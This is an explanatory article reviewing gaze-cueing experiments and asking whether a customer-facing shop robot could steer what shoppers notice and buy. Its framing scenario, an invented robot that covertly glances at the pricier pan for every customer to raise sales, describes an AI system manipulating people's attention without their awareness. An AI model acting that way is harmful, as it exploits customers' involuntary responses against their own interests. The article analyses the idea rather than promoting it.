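# Robot gaze and involuntary shifts of human attention: could a robot steer what people notice and choose?

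## What gaze cueing is and why robots raise a question about it

Gaze cueing is the shift of attention that people tend to make toward where a face is looking. The shift takes a fraction of a second and is often involuntary. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1990s, mostly with faces on computer screens. It is one route to joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same object, usually because one followed the other's gaze. Some robots now have eyes and heads that turn, and companies have begun putting robots in front of customers. A robot might therefore use this response to direct what people notice, and perhaps what they buy, without their awareness.

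Suppose a customer in a cookware shop asks a robot about frying pans. The robot accurately and fairly describes two that stand side by side on the shelf, one cheap and one expensive. But while it talks, its head and eyes turn briefly to the expensive pan. It does this with every customer because the shop earns more on that pan. The customer can see the glance, but the worry is that it shifts their attention before they have decided where to look, and that the extra attention helps to sell the pan.

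The glance is invented, but some shops already use robots. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026) reports that a Chinese company is bringing 100 humanoid robots to 100 cookware stores, where they greet shoppers and recommend pots and pans that suit their needs. Xinhua's *Wheeled robot shop assistants now serve customers in China's Hefei* (2026) describes four stores in that city where wheeled humanoids recognise goods, pick them up and hand them over. People's Daily Online's *In E China's Hefei, robots break out of the exhibition hall* (2026) describes another robot in the city, Xiaomai, which turns toward the shelves to fetch what a customer asked for and can chat while the customer waits.

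### Four links between a glance and a sale

For the glance to steer the customer in the worrying way, four things must all be true:

1. The robot's gaze shifts the customer's attention.
2. The customer does not notice the shift, or notices it and does not resist it.
3. The shift changes what the customer sees or chooses.
4. Whoever controls the robot can aim its gaze at a purpose, such as selling the expensive pan.

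Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. A gaze can speed up someone's reaction to a letter on a screen without changing what they buy. The customer might also buy the expensive pan because they took the glance as a recommendation. They could have rejected that recommendation, and involuntary attention had little to do with the choice.

The effect also shrinks at each step, from glance to attention and from attention to choice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the glance drew the attention of half the customers, and that the extra attention changed the choice of one in twenty of those. The glance would then change the choice of one customer in forty. No single customer would notice the pattern, but the effect might be valuable to a chain with a hundred stores.

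The robot's glance is in plain view, so it is not subliminal in the narrow sense of being unperceived. But the customer may not notice that their own attention moved, or that the move affected their choice. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, drew a distinction that allows for the first of these. They defined orienting as lining up the eyes or some central system in the brain with the place a signal comes from. Detection meant that the signal had reached a system that lets the person report it, by whatever response the experimenter has asked for. They hypothesized that a person could orient to something before detecting it. A customer who does notice the pull of a glance might still follow it.

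Aiming the gaze looks like the easiest of the four to achieve. *Eye, Robot* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a humanoid face that takes its target from a plain English sentence, such as "Notice the man in the white shirt". A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, identifies the part of the camera image the sentence refers to. A faster module tracks that target between the slow model's updates. A third network, trained on recordings of human head and eye movements, computes the neck and eye movements needed to look at it. The design separates where the robot looks from how it moves, so it can use the same lifelike motion for any target.

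In Hu and colleagues' demonstration, the robot followed faces, and a stationary pan on a shelf is probably no harder to target. But they have not yet measured how reliably the model picks the right target from an open-ended description, or whether people find the movement natural. To help sell pans, the robot would also have to time its glance, because a customer who is reading the price tag won't see it.

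### Which robots

The shop robot is an example of embodied AI. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), which draws on a panel discussion at an engineering congress, defines this as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device in the real world. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, contrast it with virtual AI and divide its risks into physical, informational, economic and social. A glance that leads a shopper to buy a pan causes no physical injury, so it presumably belongs among the informational or social risks.

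Most embodied AI has nothing that a person would read as a gaze. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists self-driving vehicles, drones, industrial robots and robot dogs as embodied AI, alongside humanoids. The question here concerns only robots whose eyes or head can turn so that they appear to look somewhere. Xiaomai, which People's Daily Online calls a wheeled robotic arm, is a borderline case because its turn toward the shelves indicates a direction but may not look like a gaze.

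If people's attention follows a turning head, a robot head that runs a fixed routine should shift it too, even without AI. AI mostly adds the ability to choose where the robot looks, and when, to suit the customer.

### Attention that moves without the eyes

A customer who turns to look at the expensive pan has shifted overt attention, which moves with the eyes or head. Covert attention moves while the eyes stay where they are, as when a driver looks at the road ahead but keeps track of a cyclist at the edge of vision. The two usually work together. When a flash at the edge of vision draws the eyes, covert attention gets there about 200 milliseconds before the eyes start to move, according to *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting* (Posner, Cohen and Rafal, 1982). It is less clear how tightly the two are coupled. Michael Posner, the psychologist behind much of this work, first thought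 they were largely independent. More than thirty years later, in a retrospective called *Orienting of attention* (Posner, 2014), he settled on an intermediate degree of dependence and called the issue still open.

Shifts of attention can also be voluntary or reflexive. A person makes a voluntary shift for a reason, for example because an arrow points left and the arrows are usually accurate. A reflexive shift is fast and happens even when the person has no reason to make it, or has a reason not to. Researchers often call voluntary shifts endogenous and reflexive ones exogenous.

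One way to tell involuntary shifts of attention from voluntary ones is to ask people not to shift. *Reflexive and Voluntary Orienting of Visual Attention* (Muller and Rabbitt, 1989) describes an experiment by Jonides (1981) that did this. When people were told to ignore the cue, an arrow in the centre of the screen no longer helped them respond on the side it pointed to, but a flash at the edge of vision still helped. People therefore seem able to ignore an arrow but not a flash. Muller and Rabbitt caution that people who ignore an arrow may simply choose not to work out where it points, which is easier than stopping a shift of attention once it has started.

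### One trial of Posner's task

Nobody can see a covert shift, so psychologists need an indirect way to catch one. The standard method comes from Posner, in *Orienting of Attention*, a paper of 1980 in which people had to commit their attention to a place other than the one they were looking at. One trial goes like this:

1. The person looks at a mark in the centre of a screen, with a box on either side of it, and keeps their eyes there (fixation).
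2. One of the two boxes brightens (the cue).
3. A short time passes. The cue-target interval, which papers call stimulus-onset asynchrony or SOA, runs from the start of the cue to the start of the target, and the experimenter varies it from trial to trial.
4. An asterisk appears in one of the boxes (the target).
5. The person presses a key as fast as they can. There is only one key, whichever side the asterisk is on.

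The computer records the reaction time (RT), from the appearance of the target to the key press. Over many trials, the experimenter compares the targets that appeared on the cued side with those that appeared on the other side:

effect = RT(uncued side) − RT(cued side)

If the cue did nothing, the two average response times should be about equal, so the effect should be about zero. If people respond faster on the cued side, their attention had shifted there before the target appeared.

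This inference holds only if nothing else could explain the difference, so much of the design rules out other explanations. Experimenters monitored people's eyes in case they moved. In earlier work that Posner and colleagues cite, the eyes moved by more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not change the result. People pressed the same key for both sides, so a hand readier for one side could not explain the difference. In one of Posner and colleagues' experiments, about one trial in four had no target, to guard against people pressing the key before they saw anything. To test whether brightening the box simply made a nearby target easier to see, they dimmed it instead, and the dimmed side kept its advantage.

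The effect can also be split in two. A neutral cue tells the person that a target is coming but favours neither side, and reaction times after it serve as a baseline:

benefit = RT(neutral) − RT(cued side)

cost = RT(uncued side) − RT(neutral)

The two add up to the whole effect. The split matters for the shop because it distinguishes a glance that makes the expensive pan easier to notice from one that makes the cheap pan harder to notice.

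Researchers can test whether the shift is reflexive by changing how often the cue is right. With a predictive cue, the target appears on the cued side in most trials, for example 80%, so following the cue helps people respond faster. With two boxes, a non-predictive cue is right half the time, so there is no reason to follow it. With a counter-predictive cue, the target usually appears on the other side, so it makes sense to attend there instead.

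Posner and colleagues ran the counter-predictive version with a brightening box, after which the target appeared on the opposite side 80% of the time. At first, people were still faster when the target appeared on the brightened side. By 300 milliseconds, they were faster on the opposite side, where the target was likely to be. So the flash pulled attention the wrong way, and then people corrected it. Testing only the longer interval would have missed the initial pull.

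### Putting a face in place of the flash

To turn this into a gaze-cueing task, the experimenter replaces the brightening box with a face. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*. A face in the centre of the screen looks straight ahead, then its eyes turn to the left or right. After an interval, a target appears either where the face is looking or somewhere else. The gaze-cueing effect is the difference in response speed or accuracy between the two cases, calculated the same way as in Posner's task. Because the difference can be as small as a hundredth of a second, experimenters need hundreds of trials to measure it.

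The face can also belong to a physical robot. Marchesi and colleagues describe a version in which iCub, a humanoid research robot, gives the gaze cue and can also make eye contact with the participant. They favour robots for such studies because a robot is physically present with the participant, and the experimenter can still closely control what it does. A shop owner would have the same control and could make the robot give every customer the same glance.

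A flash draws attention to the place where it occurs. When a face in the centre of the screen looks left, nothing happens on the left, so the viewer has to use the direction of the eyes to find the place, much as with an arrow. Under Muller and Rabbitt's scheme, a central cue like this should produce only a slower, voluntary shift, which people can decline to make. The scheme is probably too simple, since Posner notes later evidence that even arrows produce a shift somewhere between voluntary and involuntary. If a robot's gaze works like a flash, it should move attention quickly even when it is non-predictive or counter-predictive, and a customer in the shop would have little control over the first shift, whereas the customer could ignore a gaze that works like an arrow in Jonides's experiment.

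## How strongly and how fast human gaze shifts attention

In 1998 Chris Kelland Friesen and Alan Kingstone, psychologists at the University of Alberta, published one of the first gaze-cueing experiments. Their face was a line drawing: a circle with two small circles for eyes, a dot for a nose and a straight line for a mouth. Twenty-four students took part. One trial went like this:

1. The face appears with blank eyes, and the student looks at its nose.
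2. After 680 milliseconds, pupils appear in the eyes, looking left, right or straight ahead (the cue).
3. After another 105, 300, 600 or 1,005 milliseconds, the letter F or T appears to the left or right of the face (the target).
4. The student presses a key. The face stays on the screen until then.

The gaze was non-predictive, and Friesen and Kingstone told the students so.

Each student did three tasks, with 480 test trials in each. For detection, they pressed the space bar as soon as any letter appeared. For localization, they pressed a left-hand key if the letter was on the left and a right-hand key if it was on the right. For identification, they pressed one key for F and the other for T, wherever the letter was. If gaze prepared the hand on the looked-at side to respond, that could speed up localization, but not detection, which used one key, or identification, where the correct key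 depended on the letter.

These were the mean reaction times, in milliseconds. The last column is the gaze-cueing effect, which is the reaction time when the face looked away from the letter minus the reaction time when it looked toward it.

| Task | Cue-target interval | Toward letter | Straight ahead | Away from letter | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 105 | 335 | 350 | 347 | 12 |
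| Detection | 300 | 311 | 321 | 323 | 12 |
| Detection | 600 | 309 | 314 | 322 | 13 |
| Detection | 1,005 | 308 | 311 | 311 | 3 |
| Localization | 105 | 361 | 367 | 373 | 12 |
| Localization | 300 | 334 | 350 | 355 | 21 |
| Localization | 600 | 327 | 339 | 342 | 15 |
| Localization | 1,005 | 331 | 339 | 337 | 6 |
| Identification | 105 | 505 | 509 | 507 | 2 |
| Identification | 300 | 478 | 488 | 489 | 11 |
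| Identification | 600 | 469 | 485 | 485 | 16 |
| Identification | 1,005 | 482 | 499 | 483 | 1 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the effect is about 9 milliseconds at the shortest interval, 15 milliseconds at both 300 and 600, and 3 milliseconds at the longest. Friesen and Kingstone found a statistically reliable effect at every interval up to 600 milliseconds, but they couldn't distinguish the effect at the longest interval from zero. Error rates did not depend reliably on where the face looked, so the students were not responding faster at the expense of accuracy.

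The students' attention followed the drawing's gaze over hundreds of trials, even though they knew that the drawing was not a person and that its gaze was useless to them.

### How much is 15 milliseconds?

The effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in reaction times. The students' averages had a standard deviation of about 50 milliseconds, so the gap between a quick student and a slow one could easily be several times the size of the effect. Single responses vary more. *Investigating the reversed congruency effect of gaze* (Lorenzoni and Dalmaso, 2026) reports standard deviations of roughly 110 to 130 milliseconds for single responses to faces and arrows. If Friesen and Kingstone's trials varied as much, and someone picked at random one trial with the face looking toward the letter and one with it looking away, the response would be faster on the "toward" trial about 53 or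 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

But a small average saving in response time can still come from glances that pull attention strongly. Attention crosses a small screen quickly, so even a complete shift to the wrong side delays a response only slightly. A hypothetical average of 15 milliseconds could mean that every glance makes a difference of 15 milliseconds, or that only one glance in four shifts attention and each of those makes a difference of 60. We can't tell which from the average alone. In the second case, a robot in a shop might capture the attention of a quarter of its customers with each glance.

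How a gaze saves time is a little clearer. Alister, McKay and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the cognitive mechanisms underlying the gaze cueing effect*, fitted mathematical models of decision-making to 139,001 trials from 171 people. In these models, a person gathers evidence about the target until they have enough to respond. A gaze could let them start sooner, briefly boost their processing at the looked-at place, or improve the evidence from that place for the whole trial. An earlier start best fitted most people's data. When the face had looked the wrong way, they had to move their attention back before starting on the target. Some people seemed to get the brief boost, and there was almost no sign of a lasting improvement. If shelves work like screens, the customer would take in the expensive pan sooner after the robot's glance but wouldn't examine it more thoroughly.

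### When the effect appears and fades

Friesen and Kingstone concluded that the shift was reflexive because it was fast, occurred even though the gaze did not predict where the target would appear, disappeared within about a second, and sped up responses at the gazed-at location without slowing them elsewhere. Psychologists had found the same pattern with flashes at the edge of vision. Later work has supported the first two findings better than the other two.

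Each condition was compared with the face that looked straight ahead. At 300 milliseconds, averaged over the tasks, students were 12 milliseconds faster when the face looked toward the letter and about 3 milliseconds slower when it looked away, though the slowdown was too small to distinguish from zero. In the shop, this would mean that the glance makes the expensive pan easier to notice without making the cheap one harder to notice. However, a face that looks straight ahead may not be neutral, since it looks at the viewer, and eye contact tends to hold attention. If it slowed the students down, the real benefit was smaller than 12 milliseconds and the real slowdown was larger than 3.

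The quick fade looks doubtful now that there are many more experiments to compare. In the doctoral thesis *Virtually Valid?*, Großekathöfer (2021) combined 211 measurements of the effect from 58 studies with 2,577 participants, all using non-predictive gaze from a still picture of a face. The average effect was 13 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 15.5. The effect shrank only slowly as the time between gaze cue and target grew, from 12.9 milliseconds at a gap of 250 milliseconds to 9.9 at 1,000.

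If the face or its gaze had gone by the time the target appeared, the effect shrank steadily with time, reaching zero after about a second and a half in Großekathöfer's model. If the face was still looking, the effect did not reliably decline. Friesen and Kingstone's face stayed on the screen, so their near-zero result at 1,005 milliseconds is out of line with the rest and may be a fluke. Small experiments often miss real effects, and Großekathöfer estimates that the studies in the analysis had, on average, only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the average size. A robot that keeps looking at the pan might therefore keep some of its effect on attention, rather than losing it within a second.

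The evidence that the shift starts early is better, but an effect at 105 milliseconds doesn't mean attention had shifted by then. The pupils stayed visible while the students were responding, which took another 300 to 500 milliseconds, and attention may have shifted during that time. It must still have shifted within a few hundred milliseconds to speed up the response.

A few hundred milliseconds after a flash, people usually become slower to respond at the place where it occurred, as if attention avoids going back there. Psychologists call this inhibition of return. The gaze moved attention about as fast as a flash would, but Friesen and Kingstone saw no sign of this slowing, even at the longest interval.

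### What changes the size of the effect

*Visual attentional orienting by eye gaze* (McKay, Grainger and colleagues, 2021) pooled 423 gaze-cueing effects in healthy adults. The effect appeared for every kind of task and cue examined. Its size depended on the time between cue and target, on whether people had to detect, localize or categorize the target, on the face's expression, and on whether the face made eye contact first. It did not reliably depend on whether the face was a simple drawing, a computer-generated face or a photograph.

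Großekathöfer also found that drawings worked about as well as photographs (14 and 12 milliseconds), but found no reliable influence of the task or the expression. Both analyses draw on much the same experiments, so neither influence is safe to rely on. The result for drawings seems solid and suggests that a robot wouldn't need a lifelike face to shift attention, though lifelike faces also work. In *High-fidelity avatars for behavior and cognition research in virtual environments*, 55 people responded in 390 milliseconds when an avatar looked toward the target and in 399 when it looked away, and the effect didn't change reliably between intervals of 100 and 700 milliseconds.

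Another of Großekathöfer's comparisons is less encouraging for a robot that turns its head. The average effect was 13 milliseconds when only the eyes turned and the head faced forward, but 6 milliseconds when the head and eyes pointed the same way. This result rests on 19 measurements, all from still pictures, and a head that visibly turns toward a shelf could well have a stronger effect than a photograph of a turned one. Still, the invented robot in the cookware shop turns both its head and its eyes, and there is less laboratory evidence for that combination.

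The size of the effect also varies a great deal between studies. Chance differences between samples don't account for about 87% of the variation in Großekathöfer's data, and the factors in the analysis explained almost none of it. Measurements from the same article were very similar, which may be due to how each laboratory runs its experiments, but it isn't clear what in particular is responsible. *How Does Aging Affect Social Attention?* reports a smaller effect in older adults than in younger ones. So although the average of 13 milliseconds is a fair summary of laboratory results, it is a poor prediction for any one new setting, such as a shop.

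### Whether eyes are special

Friesen and Kingstone suggested that the human brain may be specialised to shift attention in response to gaze. A simple way to check is to replace the eyes with an arrow. Arrows also speed up responses on the side they point to, even when they don't predict where the target will appear. In their summary of this work, Lorenzoni and Dalmaso say that several studies found effects of similar size for arrows and eyes.

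This weakens the contrast in Jonides's experiment between flashes, which people could not ignore, and arrows, which they could. If an arrow shifts attention as a glance does, the shop owner could get much the same effect without a robot by putting a lit arrow above the expensive pan. Any objection to the robot's glance would then either apply to many ordinary signs or have to rest on something else, such as the trust that customers place in the robot.

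Eyes and arrows do produce opposite effects in another experiment, the spatial Stroop task. Here the eyes or arrows are themselves the target. They appear on the left or right of the screen, and the person reports which way they point while ignoring which side they are on. An arrow on the left is congruent if it points left and incongruent if it points right. People respond faster to congruent arrows, presumably because the side and the direction correspond to the same answer. With eyes, people respond faster when the side and the direction conflict. Several laboratories have replicated this reversed congruency effect.

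Lorenzoni and Dalmaso measured it again in four experiments. In Experiment 1, 60 people judged arrows an average of 41 milliseconds faster when the side and direction agreed (461 milliseconds) than when they conflicted (502). With faces the effect reversed, and people were 21 milliseconds slower when the two agreed (605 milliseconds, compared with 584). Experiment 2, with another 60 people, gave almost the same differences, 38 and 21 milliseconds.

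Researchers have not settled why the reversal happens. Some think joint attention speeds up the response to an incongruent face, because that face looks toward the middle of the screen, where the participant is also looking. To test this, Lorenzoni and Dalmaso sometimes replaced the cross in the middle with pictures of kitchen objects, reasoning that joint attention needs an object to share. The objects made no reliable difference to the reversal, even in the last two experiments, where participants had to move their eyes to the middle at the start of each trial to make the situation more like real joint attention.

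There are at least three other explanations. Eyes that look inward might seem to be looking at the participant, and eye contact might speed up the response. Eyes that look outward might draw attention away from the task. Or the cause might have little to do with eyes. Faces are visually complicated, and by the time people work out the direction, the influence of the side may have worn off or reversed. As evidence for this last explanation, Lorenzoni and Dalmaso cite experiments by Román-Caballero and colleagues in which arrows on a complicated mosaic background also produced the reversal.

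The reversal is good evidence that people judge the direction of a face differently from the direction of a plain arrow. It doesn't show which would do more to move a shop customer's attention, because only the explanation in which eyes draw attention away implies that a gaze shifts attention more strongly than an arrow.

In pooled results from 40 brain-imaging experiments with 806 participants, gaze cues activated the area around the superior temporal sulcus, a groove on the right side of the brain that helps to process where others are looking. The activity extended to a neighbouring area that researchers associate with working out what other people think. Arrows mostly activated areas further up and back, in the parietal lobes, that help to direct attention in space. No area passed the statistical threshold for both kinds of cue.

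The direct comparison between gaze and arrows gave less clear evidence of two separate systems. No area was reliably more active for gaze than for arrows, and only one region, in the left parietal lobe, was reliably more active for arrows. An area can pass the threshold for gaze and narrowly miss it for arrows even if its activity is similar for both. The experiments also mixed predictive and non-predictive cues, so some of the activity probably reflects people deliberately following a useful cue. At most, the scans suggest that people process a gaze partly as a sign of what someone else has in mind. A customer who processed a robot's gaze this way might take its glance as a hint.

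### Crowded displays and everyday scenes

Most of these experiments use one target, with nothing else to look at. The target also appears suddenly, which attracts attention by itself and may hide some of the gaze's effect. On a shelf of pans, many things compete for attention and none of them has just appeared.

In *Increased perceptual distraction and task demand enhances gaze and non-biological cuing effects*, Gregory and Jackson (2020) made the display more demanding in steps. In the first experiment, people reported which side an asterisk was on, and the other side was empty. In the second, they looked for the side where one letter T differed from the rest, while the Ts on the other side were all alike. In the third, they found a T among similar shapes and reported whether it was upright or upside down, while the other side held either a plain grid or more of those shapes. The cueing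 effect was up to six times as large in the hardest version as in the first two experiments. The harder displays increased the effect for arrows as well as for eyes.

Gregory and Jackson think that ignoring a useless cue takes some of a person's limited attention, and that a demanding display leaves less attention for this. Friesen and Kingstone's results count against another explanation, that harder tasks take longer and so stretch every difference. Their students took nearly 170 milliseconds longer to identify a letter than to detect one, but the gaze-cueing effect was no larger. Alternatively, people may have searched the looked-at side first, so that a shift to the wrong side added a whole search. Earlier experiments with distractors had mixed results. In a study without distractors, a different kind of mental load, making up random numbers, weakened the effect. A robot's glance could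 therefore be more effective in a busy shop than one would expect from the 13 milliseconds, but it would depend on what was keeping the customer busy.

Großekathöfer's thesis also includes an experiment with photographs of everyday scenes, each showing a person looking at one of two objects within reach. Ninety-three people viewed 26 of these scenes for ten seconds each. They could move their eyes freely, and a camera tracked where they looked. The experiment therefore measured overt attention, unlike the tasks in which participants kept their eyes still, which measured covert shifts.

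Viewers took an average of 1.85 seconds to first look at the object the person was looking at, and 2.41 seconds to first look at the other object. When their eyes left the person's head, they went to the gazed-at object about 10% of the time and to the other about 5%. Total looking time differed much less. Viewers spent 14.4% of the ten seconds on the gazed-at object and 13.1% on the other, a difference of roughly an eighth of a second. Half the viewers knew that a memory test on the objects would follow. They still looked at the gazed-at object earlier, but they didn't spend reliably longer on it. Neither group remembered the gazed-at objects better than the others.

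A lead of more than half a second is far larger than any in the reaction-time tasks, but it isn't evidence of a stronger reflex, because nearly two seconds is enough time to wonder what the person is looking at and decide to check. Kajopoulos, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used mobile eye trackers to study people in live interactions, and concluded that overt shifts toward where someone looks or points are not necessarily reflexive in that setting.

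### Following a stranger's gaze in the street

Passers-by have less reason than laboratory volunteers to care where a face is looking. Gallup, Hale and colleagues (2012), in *Visual attention and the acquisition of information in human crowds*, tracked the movements and head directions of 3,325 pedestrians in two studies. In one study, actors, alone or in groups of up to 15, stopped in a busy Oxford shopping street and stared for a minute at a camera on a building.

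*What are you looking at?* (Yong, 2012) reports that, on average, 27% of passers-by looked the same way as actors staring upward. More people looked up when more actors stared, but the proportion levelled off well short of everyone. The 27% averages over groups of different sizes, so a single person staring presumably drew fewer looks, and a shop robot would usually be alone. However, the count includes only people who turned their heads, and others may have shifted their attention covertly, which no street camera can record.

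Whether passers-by looked up depended strongly on their position. Yong reports that people walking toward the actors were about half as likely to look up as those behind the actors or off to the side. In another field study, Gallup, Chong and Couzin (2012) also found that people followed the gaze of someone ahead of them, whose head they saw from behind, more readily than that of someone coming toward them. People looked at the object less when oncoming pedestrians had looked at it, perhaps to avoid exchanging looks with a stranger.

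A robot that serves customers normally stands facing them, and pedestrians followed gaze least in that arrangement. But a customer who has just asked the robot about pans has no need to avoid its eyes and a good reason to look where it looks. If the customer then turns to the expensive pan, it may be hard to tell whether the robot's glance drew their attention involuntarily or they chose to follow it because they wanted advice.

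## What people notice and what they can resist

Whether a customer notices a robot's glance and whether they can resist following it are separate questions. They might see the robot turn its head and still be unable to stop their attention from following. They might also fail to notice a pull on their attention that they could easily have resisted.

There are three things the customer could be unaware of:

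1. The gaze itself. They don't see the robot look at the expensive pan.
2. The shift of attention. They see the glance but don't notice that their own attention followed it.
3. The effect on a later judgment. They know they looked at the expensive pan first, but think they bought it for its handle.

In a standard gaze-cueing task, people have to look at the centre of the screen, where the face is in full view. When they respond faster to targets on the side the face looked toward, they have shifted attention without having a reason to, but they were aware of the gaze. The task doesn't show whether they noticed the shift, because the computer records only key presses. Experimenters have to hide the gaze to test the first kind of unawareness, and to test the third they also need a judgment that the gaze might influence, such as how much people like an object.

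### Gazes too brief to see

An experimenter can hide a gaze by showing the face for a few hundredths of a second at most and then covering it with a scrambled picture, called a mask. According to *Can masked gaze and arrow stimuli elicit overt orienting of attention?* (Dalmaso, Castelli and colleagues, 2023), Sato, Okada and Toichi (2007) ran the first gaze-cueing experiment of this kind. The face appeared for less than 30 milliseconds, and its gaze did not predict where the target would appear. People still responded faster when the face had looked toward the target, although the effect was smaller than with a visible face. The effect occurred both with drawings in which only the eyes turned and with photographs in which the head turned too.

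Shahd Al-Janabi and Matthew Finkbeiner found in 2012 that a masked gaze sped up responses only when they mixed it with visible gazes that usually pointed to the target. Visible gazes worked in a range of contexts, including one where they pointed the wrong way 80% of the time. They concluded that a masked gaze has an effect only with some voluntary control, presumably because people have to be using gaze to find the target. If so, a robot's masked gaze would have little effect on a customer who wasn't looking to the robot for directions.

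Al-Janabi and Finkbeiner (2014), in *Responding to the direction of the eyes*, also questioned the earlier masked-gaze experiments because they had all asked people to report which side the target was on. A hidden gaze to the left might have prepared people to respond "left" without shifting their attention.

*Neural mechanisms underlying conscious and unconscious attentional shifts triggered by eye gaze*, a later study by Sato, Kochiyama and colleagues, had mixed results. Twenty-seven people in a brain scanner saw a gaze for 13 milliseconds, followed by a masking image. They responded faster when the gaze pointed toward the target than when the face looked straight ahead, but not reliably faster than when the gaze pointed away from the target, which is the comparison that defines the gaze-cueing effect.

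Dalmaso and colleagues ran a larger test with 80 students, after registering their predictions. Students had to look left or right as quickly as possible, depending on which of two symbols replaced a dot in the centre of the screen. At almost the same moment, an irrelevant face appeared, looking left or right. When the face stayed visible for a second, students' eyes started moving 11 milliseconds sooner if it looked in the direction they had to look. When a mask replaced the face after 8 milliseconds, its gaze made no reliable difference, although the researchers had predicted a small effect. Most of the earlier experiments showed the face for longer and measured covert attention, so this result doesn't flatly contradict them.

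### An unseen gaze and what people like

Mitsuda and Masaki (2017), in *Subliminal gaze cues increase preference levels for items in the gaze direction*, hid the gaze cue and also measured preference. In each trial, a smiling female face looked straight ahead for a second. Then its eyes turned to one side five times, for 8 milliseconds each, with masks in between. In one task, a nonsense figure appeared beside the face, and 32 students rated how much they liked it on a scale from −3 to 3. In another, they reported which side a circle was on.

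On average, the students rated the figures that the face looked toward −0.13 and the others −0.35. They responded to the circle in 323 milliseconds when the face had looked toward it and 335 milliseconds when the face had looked away. None of them reported noticing the gaze, so they presumably didn't know it had affected their attention or ratings.

This is the most direct evidence here for all three kinds of unawareness at once, but it comes from one small experiment. The circle task also asked for a left or right response, so Al-Janabi and Finkbeiner's doubt applies to it. The students whose responses the gaze sped up most were not the ones whose ratings it changed most, so the gaze may have affected liking through something other than attention.

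### Why researchers dispute the awareness checks

These experiments work only if people didn't see the gaze. To check this, Sato and colleagues showed people more masked faces after the main task and asked whether they had seen the gaze and, if so, which way it pointed. People said yes on 6.2% of trials when the gaze had lasted 13 milliseconds, 40.7% when it had lasted 53 milliseconds, and 5.6% when there had been no gaze. But someone with only a vague impression of the eyes may say no because they aren't sure.

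Another way to check whether people saw the gaze is to make them choose left or right even if they feel they are guessing. The students were correct 50.67% of the time in Dalmaso and colleagues' experiment and 50.7% in Mitsuda and Masaki's, close to the 50% expected by chance. This check can err in the other direction, because a gaze processed without awareness could improve people's guesses and make it look as if they had seen it.

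Researchers usually leave the check until the end, because asking earlier would prompt people to watch for the gaze. The check therefore measures what people could see on separate trials, when they knew what to look for. That probably makes it a stricter test, but it doesn't directly measure what they saw during the main task.

An average at chance could also hide a few people who saw the gaze, and they could be responsible for the whole gaze-cueing effect. Mitsuda and Masaki found that students who guessed the gaze's direction better tended to show a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.54. But the correlation fell to 0.09 without three students who had extreme cueing effects. One of the three was 79 milliseconds faster on the gazed-at side and guessed correctly on 27 of 40 trials. About one person in fifty would score that high by luck, so one such score among 32 students isn't surprising.

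Occasional glimpses also explain the size of the effect poorly. If the students clearly saw the gaze on a few trials and guessed on the rest, the margin of error around 50.7% means they could have seen it on at most about 7% of trials. To produce an average effect of 12 milliseconds, each glimpse would have needed an effect of about 160 milliseconds, more than ten times the usual effect of a visible gaze.

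The bigger problems are the small samples, the left-or-right responses and the lack of any effect in the largest of these experiments. A gaze that people can't see may shift attention under some conditions, but relying on that effect would be risky. It also matters less for the shop, because a motor can't turn a robot's head to a shelf and back in a hundredth of a second. Eyes drawn on a screen could move that fast, but a customer would normally see the robot glance at the pan.

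### Trying to attend the other way

If people can't help following a visible gaze, they should follow it even while trying not to. Driver, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Gaze Perception Triggers Reflexive Visuospatial Orienting* (1999), using a photograph of a woman's face. Grey patches covered her eyes for 900 milliseconds, then vanished to show them looking left or right. After another 100, 300 or 700 milliseconds, a T or an L appeared on one side, and the participant pressed a key to report which. One key was above the other, so preparing a left or right response couldn't help.

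In the most relevant version, the gaze was counter-predictive, meaning the letter was four times as likely to appear on the side the face looked away from. The experimenters reminded the ten students of this before every block of trials and told them to shift attention to the likely side.

At 300 milliseconds, the students were still faster on the side where the face was looking, though there was no reliable difference at 100. By 700, they were slightly but not reliably faster on the likely side. Eight other students who had done the same task with a non-predictive gaze were clearly faster on the gazed-at side at both 300 and 700 milliseconds. Knowing that the gaze was misleading therefore made a large difference at 700 milliseconds but no reliable difference at 300.

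Ten people is a very small sample, and a comparison with eight others could easily miss a moderate weakening of the effect at 300 milliseconds. Friesen and Kingstone followed this up with Jelena Ristic in a better-designed 2004 study, *Attentional Effects of Counterpredictive Gaze and Arrow Cues*. The target could appear to the left or right of a drawn face, or above or below it, and 75% of the time it appeared opposite the place the face looked at. On every trial, two of the places were neither gazed at nor likely to contain the target, and these provided a baseline.

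Twenty-four students did 1,440 trials each, pressing a single key whenever a letter appeared. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds. The last two columns show how much faster they responded at the gazed-at and likely places than at the baseline places.

| Cue-target interval | Gazed-at place | Likely place | Baseline places | Gain from gaze | Gain from expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
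| 105 | 385 | 390 | 397 | 12 | 7 |
| 600 | 356 | 355 | 367 | 11 | 12 |
| 1,200 | 354 | 338 | 356 | 2 | 18 |
| 1,800 | 349 | 346 | 357 | 8 | 11 |

The gain from gaze was reliable at 105 and 600 milliseconds but not later. The gain from expectation was reliable from 600 milliseconds on. So the gaze pulled the students' attention first, and by 600 milliseconds they could also attend to the place where they expected the letter. The experimenters tracked the eyes of seven students and found that they moved on only 2.7% of trials, so attention mostly shifted without eye movement.

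The table may also explain why Driver and colleagues found so little at 700 milliseconds. With only two places, an experimenter has to compare the gazed-at place with the likely one. At 600 milliseconds that difference is 1 millisecond, so gaze appears to have no effect, even though the students were faster than baseline at both places. They may have attended to both places at once, or switched between them from trial to trial. Friesen and colleagues think they more likely attended to both at once, because switching should have made response times more variable, and they weren't.

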